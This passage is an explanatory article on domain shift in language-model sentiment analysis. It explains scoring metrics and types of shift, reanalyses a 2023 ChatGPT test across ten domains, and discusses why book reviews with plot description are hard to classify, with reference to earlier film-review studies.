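# Domain shift in language-model sentiment analysis: book reviews and medical text compared with product reviews

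## Sentiment tasks, scores and domain shift

Sentiment analysis automatically judges whether the writer of a text, such as a review, post or report, is pleased, displeased or neither. Manufacturers use it on customer reviews, and researchers use it on social media, news and medical writing. Early systems looked up words in lists of positive and negative terms, and later ones learned from thousands of labeled reviews. Since late 2022, many people have asked a large language model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to do it. Such a model is trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and then trained to follow written instructions.

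Language models do well at sentiment analysis on ordinary product reviews, but they have scored lower on book reviews and medical text. A 2023 test of ChatGPT on ten kinds of text measured the gap. This problem is usually called domain shift, which means any difference between the text a model was trained or tuned on and the text it later has to handle. A domain is a body of text that shares a subject and a way of writing, such as book reviews or intensive-care notes.

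Domain shift is a broad term that covers unfamiliar words, a different mix of positive and negative texts, and a change in what "positive" means. These problems need different fixes. A low score can also come from the task itself or the scoring method, even without domain shift.

### One sentence, three tasks

Take an invented sentence from a laptop review: "The battery life is superb, but the keyboard feels cheap, and it ships with Windows 11."

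Whole-text sentiment classification gives a text one label, usually positive, negative or neutral. None of these labels fits well when the writer likes one thing and dislikes another. Even "neutral" is a poor description of someone with two definite opinions.

Aspect sentiment classification avoids the problem because the user tells the model which aspect to classify. An aspect is the thing in a sentence that an opinion is about. The correct label is positive for "battery life", negative for "keyboard", and neutral for "Windows 11", which the writer only mentions.

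In end-to-end extraction, the model has to find the aspects itself and return each one with its sentiment, such as "battery life, positive", "keyboard, negative" and "Windows 11, neutral". This allows more kinds of error than when the aspects are given. The model can miss an aspect, invent one, name the right one in the wrong words, or find it and misjudge the sentiment. Its output also has to match the annotation rules, and some rules keep an aspect like "Windows 11", which attracts no opinion, while others drop it. A model that interprets the sentence correctly can therefore still lose points, and the risk grows in domains where it is less obvious what the writer is talking about.

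### How answers become a score

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the annotators' labels. It treats every answer alike, so common labels dominate it.

The F1 score is computed separately for each class and combines precision and recall. For the negative class, precision is the share of texts the model labelled negative that are negative, and recall is the share of negative texts that the model labelled negative. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the separate classes, so a class with five examples counts as much as a class with five hundred.

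The usual measure for end-to-end extraction is exact-match F1, which counts a pair as correct only if both the aspect and the sentiment match the annotated pair word for word. Precision is the share of the model's pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotated pairs that the model produced. If the model outputs "battery" where the annotators wrote "battery life", the pair is wrong, which lowers both precision and recall. Some researchers therefore also report a human-corrected score, which they compute after people have reviewed the rejected answers and accepted the reasonable ones.

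A made-up test shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose ten laptop sentences contain one aspect each, and the annotators marked seven as positive, two as negative and one as neutral. Model A labels all ten positive. Model B labels both negatives and the neutral correctly, but only three of the seven positives, and it labels two of the other positives negative and two neutral. Both models then extract the aspects too, giving one aspect-sentiment pair per sentence and keeping the same sentiment labels. Model A copies the annotators' wording exactly. Model B words the aspect slightly differently in three of the six sentences it labelled correctly.

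| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Exact-match F1 | Human-corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Model A has the higher accuracy even though it has learned nothing about sentiment. Its macro F1 is low because its F1 is 0.82 on positives and zero on the other two classes. Model B is forty points behind on exact-match F1, but thirty of those points come from differences in wording.

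Macro F1 can change sharply with a single prediction when a class is rare. If Model B had labeled the only neutral sentence positive, its macro F1 would have dropped from 0.59 to 0.40. This is one reason to report confidence intervals when comparing domains.

### Three ways for a domain to differ

If x is a text and y is its label, p(x) is the probability that the text appears in a domain, p(y) is the proportion of texts there with that label, and p(y|x) is the probability that the text deserves that label. A model is trained under one set of these probabilities, marked with the subscript "train", and used under another, marked "test".

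Under covariate shift, the texts differ between training and test data, but the right label for any given text stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write this as p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x) while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x) in their survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Book and kitchen reviews are a clear example. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) illustrate the shift with "packed with fascinating info" and "plot is very predictable" for books, and "a breeze to clean up" and "leaking on my countertop" for kitchen products. Each phrase would keep its label in the other domain but would rarely appear there.

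Label shift means that the proportions of labels differ between training and test data, so p_train(y) ≠ p_test(y). Reviews of a kettle on a shop's website may be mostly favourable, while messages to the maker's returns desk about the same kettle are mostly complaints. Label shift alone can change a model's score. Model A above, which always answers "positive", would fall from 70% accuracy to 50% on a set with equal numbers of positive and negative texts.

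Label shift also changes the best guess for an ambiguous text. Suppose the phrase "it does the job" appears in 10% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and leave out neutral reviews. Where 80% of reviews are positive, the chance that a review with this phrase is positive is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds. Where only half are positive, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third. The best guess changes from positive to negative even though people write the same way in both places. The three kinds of shift therefore overlap. Strict definitions of label shift hold p(x|y), the way people write given their opinion, fixed, but p(y|x) still changes because the proportions of positive and negative reviews change. Reweighting can correct for this if the new proportions are known.

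Such reweighting does not help with concept shift, where the same words deserve a different label because their meaning has changed, so that p_train(y|x) ≠ p_test(y|x). For example, "The result was negative" is a complaint in a review of a skin cream but good news after a cancer scan. Tamang and colleagues also use the term for classes absent from the training data, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, but the narrower sense is the one that matters for sentiment.

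Concept shift often depends on how much information the model has. The sentence about the result is ambiguous only when its source is unknown. Let z be the context outside the sentence, such as the kind of document, who wrote it and who labelled it. Then p(y|x) is an average of p(y|x,z) over the values of z that are likely for that sentence, so it can change between domains even if p(y|x,z) does not. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) builds on this point by splitting shift into a part that a model can observe in the text and a part it cannot. The unobservable part includes facts about the writers and annotators, and anything a human reader would notice but that is lost when the model turns text into numbers. An apparent change of meaning may therefore be missing context, which is much easier to supply than a new meaning.

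### Amazon reviews in 2007

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) gave the standard demonstration of domain shift in sentiment analysis in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. They trained a simple classifier on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested it on reviews of another, using books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer as negative, and discarded three-star reviews as ambiguous. Each kind of product had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, split into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing, plus thousands of unlabelled reviews.

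Bollegala, Weir and Carroll (2011), in *Using Multiple Sources to Construct a Sentiment Sensitive Thesaurus*, explain why a classifier trained on one kind of review does worse on another. The classifier learns a positive or negative weight for each word or word pair from the labelled reviews. One kitchen review in the collection complains that a set of knives is "already showing spots of rust". Book reviews hardly ever mention rust, so a classifier trained only on them has no weight for the word. It has none for "delicious" either. It can still use "disappointed", which appears in reviews of both books and knives.

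Structural correspondence learning, the method in the 2007 paper, first picks pivots, which are words that are common in both domains and predict the label well in the labelled domain. It then uses the unlabelled reviews to learn which other words predict the pivots. If "rust" often appears with "disappointed" in unlabelled kitchen reviews, the classifier can treat "rust" as negative even if the word never appeared in a labelled review.

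Blitzer and colleagues reported that their improved version of the method cut the error due to the change of domain by an average of 46%, compared with a classifier that made no adjustment. In *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink* (2013), Mansour, Refaei and colleagues later compared the published scores with those of two classifiers of their own. One was trained and tested on the same kind of review, and the second, an "all-in-one" classifier, was trained on the other three kinds together with no adaptation.

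| Accuracy (%) on reviews of | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind in training (Mansour and colleagues) | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| One other kind in training, with adaptation (Blitzer and colleagues) | 74.6 | 76.3 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| Three other kinds in training, no adaptation (Mansour and colleagues) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

After adaptation, the average loss was still about five points, and books lost the most, at 6.9. If adaptation had cut the loss by 46%, the unadapted classifier would have lost roughly nine or ten points. This estimate is rough because the top row is a rerun with a slightly different classifier, but it fits a later measurement. In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015), error rates on the same four kinds of review differed by up to 10 points between a classifier trained on another domain and one trained on the target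 domain.

The classic gap between product reviews looks almost entirely like covariate shift. Label shift cannot explain it, because every domain was built with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. That leaves unfamiliar words and changed meanings, and Mansour and colleagues have evidence on both from a larger collection of 27 domains (25 kinds of Amazon product, hotel reviews and tweets). On average, only 12.5% of the word features in one domain also occurred in another, but words rarely changed polarity. Among the 1,000 most informative features of each domain, "waste" appeared in 20 domains and was negative in all of them. "Highly" appeared in 23 and flipped only in tools and hardware, which had just 28 labelled reviews, so even that flip could be noise. "Refund" was negative nearly everywhere, with gourmet food as the exception.

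The evidence that words rarely change polarity between domains comes only from review sites and Twitter. Product reviewers all judge whether something was worth having, so words of praise are unlikely to change polarity often from one product to another. Doctors write about patients for a different purpose, so the rarity of such changes between reviews of blenders and DVDs is weak evidence about medical text.

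### What counts as outside the web?

In the 2007 experiment, the model was trained on 1,600 reviews of one type of product, such as electronics, so a book review was clearly from a different domain. The distinction between domains becomes less clear as the training text gets broader.

The accuracy gap caused by domain shift was already disappearing in 2013. When Mansour and colleagues trained a classifier on 26 domains and tested it on the remaining one, book reviews, it scored 87.5%, against 87.2% for a classifier trained on book reviews alone. Across all 27 domains, the difference between the two approaches was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The cross-domain classifier scored 68.5% on tweets, but a classifier trained on tweets scored only 72.8%. Most of the shortfall on tweets therefore came from the tweets themselves, which are short and lack context, and from their labels,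 which were mapped from moods to positive or negative. Separating these causes from domain shift requires a supervised baseline, meaning a smaller model trained on labelled examples from the same domain.

General pre-training shrank the classic gap further. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was pre-trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books before being fine-tuned on labelled reviews. In *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023), a BERT model fine-tuned on Amazon book reviews classified 90.6% of DVD reviews correctly, 90.7% of electronics reviews and 91.9% of kitchen reviews. Fine-tuned on DVD reviews, it classified 91.1% of book reviews correctly. All four scores are higher than the same-domain scores in the table above. The paper's full adaptation method added between 0.4 and 2.8 points on these pairs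 and on DVD-to-electronics.

A current chat model has no single source domain, because its first training stage, pre-training, covers a large part of the public web, including many book reviews, patient forums and pages about drugs. For such a model, text "outside" the training domain has to mean roughly text of a kind that was rare in training, which is a matter of degree and has to be measured. Exact wording can't be the test, because nearly every new review, whether of a laptop or a book, is a string of words that nobody has written before. Hospital notes are probably rare in training, because privacy law keeps most of them off the web, whereas book reviews are presumably common. If so, domain shift in the sense of unfamiliar text is a much better candidate explanation for a drop in scores on intensive-care notes than on book reviews.

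Developers then train the model on example requests paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. This adds a second training distribution, much smaller than the first and made of requests instead of web pages. A model may have been trained on a million book reviews but on very few requests to list every aspect a review mentions and the sentiment towards each.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) isolated this second distribution using WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English prompts by date, type of user and place. For each comparison, they tuned two copies of the same base model. They tuned one on prompts from an earlier period, another type of user or another place, and the other on prompts that matched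 the test. GPT-4o then judged the two copies' answers to the same 100 test prompts. The study used three fairly small base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and covered 192 such settings.

The mismatched copy lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference lay in the type of user. A 73% loss rate is not a 73-point fall in accuracy, because a copy that gave slightly worse answers every time would lose nearly all its comparisons while doing its job almost as well. The paper's phrase "large performance drops" can therefore mislead. The prompts were also general requests, not sentiment analysis tasks. But both copies had identical pre-training, so broad pre-training did not cancel the effect of a mismatch in the tuning data.

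Seegmiller and Preum also measured the shift directly, which they say earlier robustness tests mostly assumed. One of their measures, MAUVE, scores how far two samples of text overlap, with values near 0 meaning very little overlap. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places. So it is possible to measure how far text falls outside the tuning data, at least when that data is known. However, Tamang and colleagues note that the field has not yet settled how best to detect shift in complex real-world data.

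Direct measurement can still miss differences between domains. Two sets of reviews could look alike on every measure of the text but differ in who labelled them and by what rules. Lin and colleagues show how much such omitted variables, z, can distort an estimate of a model's performance on a target domain when the estimate is made from labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts. The resulting error is at most ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν. An analyst can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ grows when the model's representation of the text is a poor guide to where the model will go wrong, and ν grows when the two domains overlap poorly. The other three factors depend on the omitted variables. C_Y is how much these variables would add to the prediction of the model's errors, C_D is how much they would add to telling the domains apart, and ρ is how closely those two contributions go together.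 Without labels from the target domain, an analyst can only assume a plausible range for these three.

Outsiders cannot compute how far a set of book reviews lies from ChatGPT's training text, because MAUVE needs a sample of both and OpenAI has not published the training text. Nor can they rule out contamination, where the test reviews were part of the training text and inflate the score. The case for domain shift in ChatGPT therefore has to start from the scores, but hard sentences, strict word-for-word matching or inconsistent annotators can also produce a low score on book reviews.

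## The 2023 ChatGPT test on ten domains

The claim that ChatGPT judges product reviews better than books or medical text comes from *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* by Wang, Xie and colleagues, posted in April 2023 and revised in February 2024. They wanted to know whether one general model could replace sentiment systems trained separately for each kind of text. Their evaluation included the ten-domain test. It also compared ChatGPT with BERT and the best published systems on film, restaurant and laptop reviews, on sentences containing negation or speculation, and on finding the causes of emotions in Chinese news.

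### Model, prompts and sentences

The team tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. They set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the same input gave nearly the same answer each time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists this version as shut down on 13 September 2024, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

The team asked ChatGPT for three candidate prompts per task, tested them on about 50 training examples and kept the best one. The classification prompt contained a sentence and a request for the "sentiment polarity" of a named aspect, but did not list the possible labels. The extraction prompt was "Given a review, extract the aspect term(s) and determine their corresponding sentiment polarity," with no definition of an aspect. The paper lists one prompt per task, so the team presumably called tweets and news headlines reviews too. ChatGPT's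 answers followed no fixed format, and the team read and recorded them by hand.

Wang and colleagues sampled 30 examples from each of ten existing datasets, which made 300 for aspect sentiment classification and 300 for end-to-end extraction. The domains were restaurants, laptops, electronic devices, services, books, clothing, hotels, general tweets, financial news headlines and medicine. The medicine set comes from *METS-CoV* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of tweets about COVID-19, and contains no clinical notes. The book, clothing and hotel sentences come from *Challenges for Open-domain Targeted Sentiment Analysis* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2022), which annotated whole reviews. Wang and colleagues took single sentences from those reviews.

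ChatGPT saw no worked examples in the main comparison. Its competitor was BERT, which the team trained in three ways:

- on one dataset only, either restaurants or laptops;
- on nine datasets, leaving out the one under test;
- on the domain under test itself, which gives the supervised baseline.

Each BERT model's score is an average over three random seeds. The scores for BERT trained on the nine other domains show how much ordinary domain shift lowers a conventional model's performance.

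### Judging the sentiment of a given aspect

Each cell below gives accuracy and then macro F1, in percent.

| Domain | ChatGPT, no examples | BERT trained on the nine other domains | BERT trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 83.3 / 61 | 80.0 / 70 | 81.1 / 75 |
| Laptops | 73.3 / 53 | 76.7 / 60 | 77.8 / 73 |
| Devices | 96.7 / 99 | 94.4 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Clothing | 70.0 / 60 | 76.7 / 62 | 80.0 / 58 |
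| Books | 60.0 / 51 | 62.2 / 46 | 71.1 / 57 |
| Financial headlines | 86.7 / 72 | 31.1 / 32 | 82.2 / 79 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 76.7 / 56 | 38.9 / 36 | 61.1 / 59 |

ChatGPT's accuracy averaged about 78% across the ten domains. This matched the supervised baseline and was eight points higher than BERT trained on the nine other domains. Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence of a compelling ability to work in any domain.

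ChatGPT's eight-point average lead over BERT comes entirely from two domains where BERT did badly. BERT trained on nine other datasets got only 31% of the financial headlines and 39% of the COVID-19 tweets right. On the other eight domains, it was ahead of ChatGPT by one to two points on average. BERT trained on restaurant reviews alone scored 76% on the headlines, so the extra datasets must have lowered its score. Wang and colleagues point out this drop, which may have happened because the datasets use different labels. Luo and colleagues, for instance, used "mixed" where others use "neutral".

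Of the ten domains, ChatGPT was least accurate on books. It judged 18 of the 30 aspects correctly, compared with 21 for clothing, 22 for laptops and 29 for devices. The four-aspect gap between books and laptops is weak evidence by itself. The supervised baseline also scored lower on books than on most domains, at 71.1%, so part of ChatGPT's low score is due to sentences or labels that would be difficult for any model.

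ChatGPT's accuracy was 11 points below that baseline on books and 10 points below it on clothing. Its macro F1 was also six points below the baseline on books, but slightly above it on clothing (60 against 58). The deficit on books is therefore more likely to reflect a real weakness in judging sentiment, because it appears on both measures.

The COVID-19 tweets gave the opposite result. ChatGPT's accuracy was 76.67%, against 61.11% for the supervised baseline, even though the baseline was trained on tweets from the same collection. ChatGPT's macro F1 was slightly lower, at 55.56 against 58.53, which suggests it was weaker on the rarer labels. The pattern was similar on the full restaurant and laptop test sets, where ChatGPT roughly matched BERT's accuracy but had a lower macro F1. Wang and colleagues attributed this to difficulty with neutral aspects.

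The three-point deficit in macro F1 means very little, because macro F1 on a 30-sentence sample can be off by ten points or more. The paper also reports results on the full test sets for restaurants and laptops, which allow a rough check of the samples. Macro F1 was 53 on the laptop sample and 67 on the full set, and for restaurants it was 61 and 71. Accuracy on laptops differed less, at 73.3% on the sample and 76.4% on all 632 aspects. The lead in accuracy, about five tweets out of 30, is somewhat more reliable.

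The paper also reports a result on restaurant and laptop reviews that is relevant to book reviews. Some sentences convey an opinion without an opinion word, as when a laptop buyer writes that the battery lasted an hour. On restaurant sentences of this kind, ChatGPT's macro F1 was 56.3, against 65.5 for fine-tuned BERT. On laptop sentences it was 52.7 against 69.5. Across all sentences, ChatGPT trailed by about 7.5 points in both domains, so the gap was wider for implied opinions. If book reviewers imply their opinions more often than laptop buyers do, ChatGPT would score lower on books even if the vocabulary were familiar. The ten-domain test did not measure how often book reviewers do this.

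### Finding the aspects as well

The scores for end-to-end extraction are F1 in percent. The human-corrected column applies only to ChatGPT; all the other scores use exact matching.

| Domain | ChatGPT, exact match | ChatGPT, human-corrected | BERT trained on the nine other domains | BERT trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 72.73 | 82.22 | 71.10 | 76.55 |
| Hotels | 50.60 | 62.50 | 74.85 | 88.67 |
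| Laptops | 45.45 | 64.00 | 59.36 | 68.02 |
| Devices | 41.86 | 69.23 | 58.87 | 75.39 |
| Clothing | 25.71 | 34.78 | 50.72 | 67.97 |
| Books | 21.92 | 29.41 | 46.64 | 61.17 |
| Financial headlines | 38.36 | 76.92 | 14.21 | 79.32 |
| General tweets | 19.18 | 52.63 | 42.90 | 78.84 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 3.92 | 9.88 | 10.27 | 71.71 |

Under exact matching, ChatGPT's score on books was less than half its score on laptops, and its score on the COVID-19 tweets was close to zero. Its score on clothing, an ordinary product domain, was less than four points above its score on books but about 20 points below its score on laptops. A summary that compares "product reviews" with "books" hides this variation among products.

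The book and clothing sentences come from the same collection, for which Luo and colleagues annotated complete reviews. A target in these reviews can be a nested item, such as a restaurant's food and then the price of that food, so a single sentence may not contain everything the annotators relied on. This missing context could lower the scores for both domains even if subject matter had no effect. It can't fully explain them, though, because the hotel sentences come from the same collection and ChatGPT scored 50.60 on them.

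Comparing the two tasks gives a rough estimate of how many points ChatGPT lost by missing annotated aspects, wording them differently or adding extra ones. Without those errors, its extraction F1 would have equalled its classification accuracy. On laptops its accuracy was 73 and its F1 was 45, so it lost about 28 points this way. It lost 44 points on clothing, 38 on books and 73 on the COVID-19 tweets. These estimates are crude because the sentences in the two tasks may have differed, and the aspects ChatGPT missed may have been harder to judge than those it found.

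ChatGPT lost points in different ways on the two domains that the paper treats as difficult. On books, it lost 40 points by misjudging sentiment and a similar number in extraction. On the COVID-19 tweets, it lost 23 points on sentiment and nearly all the rest in extraction. It lost more points in extraction on clothing than on books, so extraction is unlikely to explain a difficulty specific to books.

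On the COVID-19 tweets, BERT scored 10.27 when trained on the nine other domains and 71.71 when trained on the tweets themselves, so a fairly small model could learn what the annotators wanted once it had seen examples. The tweet format alone does not explain ChatGPT's difficulty, because its human-corrected score on general tweets was 52.63. The more likely obstacle is this dataset's choice of aspects. The prompt did not explain them and never mentioned drugs, vaccines or symptoms.

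### How people corrected the scores

Wang and colleagues suspected that exact matching was rejecting sensible answers, so they went through ChatGPT's extractions by hand under three rules.

Under one rule, the reviewers deleted any extra pair ChatGPT returned that was reasonable but missing from the annotations, so it no longer counted as a mistake. For a laptop described as super fast with outstanding graphics, ChatGPT returned both speed and graphics, but the annotators had marked only graphics, so the reviewers removed "speed". Unreasonable extras stayed in and lowered the score.

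Another rule allowed wrong boundaries if the aspect was still clear and the sentiment was right. "Processor" counted as a match for "i5 processor", and "hardware problems" for "hardware". The remaining rule allowed paraphrases. In "Runs real quick", the annotated aspect is "Runs", but ChatGPT answered "Speed/Performance", which most readers would consider the better answer.

The effect on the score follows from the formula. Let C be the number of correct pairs, M the number of pairs the model returned and A the number the annotators marked. Then

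F1 = 2C / (M + A).

Deleting extras lowers M, and accepting near misses raises C. Each domain has 30 sentences, so the counts are small enough to work out from the published scores. For books, the smallest whole numbers that fit the scores are C = 8 and M + A = 73 before correction (16/73 = 21.92%), and C = 10 and M + A = 68 afterwards (20/68 = 29.41%). The reviewers therefore probably accepted two near misses and deleted five extras.

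By the same reasoning, three near misses were accepted and one extra was deleted for clothing. For the COVID-19 tweets, two near misses were accepted and about 21 extras were deleted, after which only 4 pairs were correct, with M + A = 81. ChatGPT named many things in the tweets that the annotators had not marked, and most of its list could not be matched to theirs even under lenient judging.

The correction raised the average score over ten domains from 36.55 to 54.55. On the full test sets, it raised the score for restaurants from 69.14 to 83.86 and for laptops from 49.11 to 72.77, above the best trained systems of the time (78.68 and 70.32). Financial headlines gained 39 points, general tweets 33 and devices 27, while clothing gained nine, books seven and a half, and COVID-19 tweets six. Strict wording therefore explained much of the low scores in domains such as finance, but little in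 books, clothing and COVID-19 tweets.

These corrected scores favour ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation "very lenient" and admit that it may be unfair to the baselines, whose answers were not reviewed this way. A trained BERT also makes near misses, although probably fewer, because it has learned how the annotators mark the boundaries. ChatGPT's corrected average is higher than that of BERT trained on nine other domains (47.66), but ChatGPT still scored lower on books, clothing, hotels and COVID-19 tweets. The leniency strengthens the finding about these weak domains, because reviewers relaxed the rules only for ChatGPT.

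Later researchers have looked for fairer ways to score generated answers. *From Annotation to Adaptation* (2025) defines precision and recall with an adjustable threshold, so that partial matches and differences in wording can count. At the strictest setting, only exact matches count. Researchers could apply such a measure to every system. Another approach is to replace free wording with a fixed list. Şilcenco, Machado and colleagues (2025), in *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, labelled 10,814 reviews of physical shops with eight aspect categories, and both GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 exceeded 85% accuracy. This suggests that newer models handle customer reviews well, but the test covered only shops, not books or medicine.

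### What Wang and colleagues concluded

They concluded that ChatGPT could already serve as a "universal and well-behaved sentiment analyzer", in place of a specialised system for each domain or dataset. But they found its performance "quite limited in a few specific domains" and suggested research on adaptation to rare languages and domains.

On the full test sets, ChatGPT did worse on laptops than on restaurants. The researchers speculated that it had seen the technical terms in laptop reviews less often in pre-training, and they explained its weak results on tweets, headlines and medicine the same way. Based on two example sentences, they attributed its weak results on books to unusual expressions and plot descriptions that ordinary product reviews lack.

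The rarity explanation fits the scores only in part. If unfamiliar medical language had been the main obstacle, ChatGPT should have had trouble judging the sentiment in the COVID-19 tweets, but it did better than a model trained on them. Clothing reviews are common on the web, yet ChatGPT extracted their aspects almost as poorly as those of books. The claim about laptops remains a guess because ChatGPT's training text is unpublished. Familiarity may still matter for some domains, but these scores do not establish that.

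The paper is more cautious than its headline about whether to train a specialised model. ChatGPT remained behind the best trained systems on most tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt, and the authors warn that longer prompts raise cost and delay. The domain tables suggest that the value of training depends on the task. For judging the sentiment of a given aspect, a general model without any examples was about as good as a BERT model trained on the domain, with books and clothing as the main exceptions. For extraction under a fixed annotation scheme, training on labelled examples from the domain helped greatly. On the COVID-19 tweets, the same kind of model scored 72 with that training and 10 without it.

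Larger comparisons support that division. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) covered 13 tasks on 26 datasets and found that large models performed satisfactorily on simple tasks but lagged on those that need structured output. They clearly beat small models when only a few labelled examples were available, so the case for training a specialised model depends on having enough labels. A specialised model can also be large. In *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2025) fine-tuned open models on four tasks and eight English datasets, and the best of them, Orca 2, beat the previous best results on all four tasks. Without fine-tuning, the models they tested struggled even with a few examples in the prompt.

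## Book reviews: plot descriptions, idioms and divided opinions

Wang and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's low score on book reviews to plot descriptions and unusual expressions. They supported this with only two example sentences, but the explanation is plausible. Nearly every emotional word in a laptop review is about the laptop. A review of a novel also describes its characters and events, so a mention of a death may be part of the plot summary rather than a complaint about the book.

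### A favourable review, sentence by sentence

Here is an invented review by a reader who gave a novel five stars:

> Marta's son drowns in the first chapter, and by the third her husband has drunk himself to death. Her brother-in-law Tomas is a vile, cowardly man. The middle section drags. The last fifty pages are devastating. I missed my stop twice. Clear your weekend.

Suppose someone asks a model to list every aspect of the book and the sentiment towards each.

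The opening sentence describes the plot without expressing an opinion, so the correct output is an empty list. A model that relies on the tone of the words will return "Marta's son, negative" and "husband, negative".

The sentence about Tomas is harder to label because it does express an opinion. But the opinion is about a character, and readers often enjoy a good villain. Annotators might therefore disagree, and the model's score depends on whose label is treated as correct. One might mark Tomas as negative because the reviewer plainly dislikes him. Another might mark nothing because the reviewer has not yet said whether the book is any good. A third might label the sentence as praise for the characterisation.

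"The middle section drags" is an ordinary complaint, and the only one in the review.

"Devastating" can be praise in a book review, but in a phone review it might describe a crack in the screen. Considered alone, the word shows concept shift because its sentiment differs between the two domains. The rest of the sentence removes most of the ambiguity for anyone who knows that people read novels partly to be upset by them.

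"I missed my stop twice" contains no opinion word and no aspect. The reader has to infer that the reviewer was too absorbed in the book to get off the bus or train. In a review of a navigation app, the same sentence would be a complaint. "Clear your weekend" recommends a novel, but it would be a warning in a review of a flat-pack wardrobe. Both sentences are easy to interpret when the reader knows their source, but in the ChatGPT test, sentences like these would have appeared without it.

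Suppose the annotators marked two pairs, "middle section, negative" and "last fifty pages, positive". The model returns five pairs, all negative: the son, the husband, Tomas, the middle section and the last fifty pages. Only one is correct, so F1 = 2 × 1 / (5 + 2) = 0.29. If a lenient human checker deletes Tomas as a reasonable extra, the score rises only to 0.33. Human correction removes differences in wording but not mistakes about what the reviewer is judging, which fits the small gain from correction on books in the ChatGPT test.

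### Film reviews before language models

Researchers met this problem long before ChatGPT, in film reviews. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), classified 410 reviews from the consumer site Epinions without any labelled training examples. His program picked out two-word phrases containing an adjective or adverb, such as "subtle nuances". It then asked the search engine AltaVista how often each phrase appeared within ten words of "excellent" and how often within ten words of "poor". The score of a phrase, its semantic orientation, was

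SO = log [ hits(phrase near "excellent") × hits("poor") / ( hits(phrase near "poor") × hits("excellent") ) ].

The score is positive if the phrase appears with "excellent" more often than with "poor", after adjusting for how common those two words are. The program classified a review as favourable if the average score of its phrases was above zero.

The program got 84.00% of the car reviews right, 80.00% of the bank reviews, 70.53% of the travel reviews and 65.83% of the film reviews. The samples were small, with 75 car reviews and 120 film reviews, but the 18-point gap between those two groups is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Domain shift in the usual sense can't explain the gap either, because the program had no training domain and took its word associations from about 350 million web pages. The film reviews were harder for a method that adds up the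 tone of phrases.

Turney's program classified 26 of the 60 favourable film reviews as unfavourable, but only 15 of the 60 unfavourable reviews as favourable. He suggested that good films often contain violence and death, and that describing them lowers a review's average score. One reviewer who gave *The Matrix* five stars loved how an actor's slow speech made his character seem "even more evil". The phrase "more evil" scored −4.384, which means that it was much more strongly associated with "poor" than with "excellent".

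Turney tried to correct for plot descriptions that lowered film reviews' scores by adding a constant to every score, but accuracy did not improve. He explained that unfavourable reviews also describe pleasant scenes. One reviewer who did not recommend *Pearl Harbor* mentioned the "blue skies" from which Japanese planes were swooping. Plot words therefore push scores in both directions, so raising a model's scores for all book reviews would not fix the errors.

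Turney also distinguished the elements of a film from the film as a whole. A car with good parts is usually a good car, but a film with likeable characters and pretty scenery can still be bad. Holiday reviews seem to have some of the same problem, since good beaches do not guarantee a good holiday, and accuracy on reviews of Cancún was only 64.41%. He wondered whether a program could tag each sentence as about the elements or the whole.

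Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, removed plot description from film reviews and classified what was left. The sentence "The protagonist tries to protect her good name", for example, contains "good" but could easily come from a hostile review. To train a filter, they took 5,000 snippets of opinion from the review site Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on the Internet Movie Database. The filter labelled each sentence in a review as subjective or objective, and they discarded the objective ones. They then tested two standard classifiers on 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable film reviews.

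| Accuracy (%) | Full review | Opinion sentences only | Discarded sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 82.8 | 86.4 | 71 |
| Support vector machine | 87.15 | 86.4 | 67 |

Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence, gained a statistically significant 3.6 points. The support vector machine, which learns its word weights jointly, had a small loss that was not significant. Perhaps it had already learned from the labelled film reviews that plot words are weak evidence of the verdict. If so, plot description mainly hurts systems that have not learned how people write in the domain, which would include a general model given a book review and no examples.

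The sentences that the filter discarded still gave 71% and 67% accuracy, whereas guessing would give 50% because there were equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. Some of these sentences were probably opinions that the filter had misjudged, but reviewers may also retell a story differently when they enjoyed it, so deleting all plot description may discard some evidence. Pang and Lee also found that the last sentences of a review predicted the verdict much better than the first ones, presumably because reviewers tend to tell the story first and judge it afterwards.

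### Books and clothing under one annotation scheme

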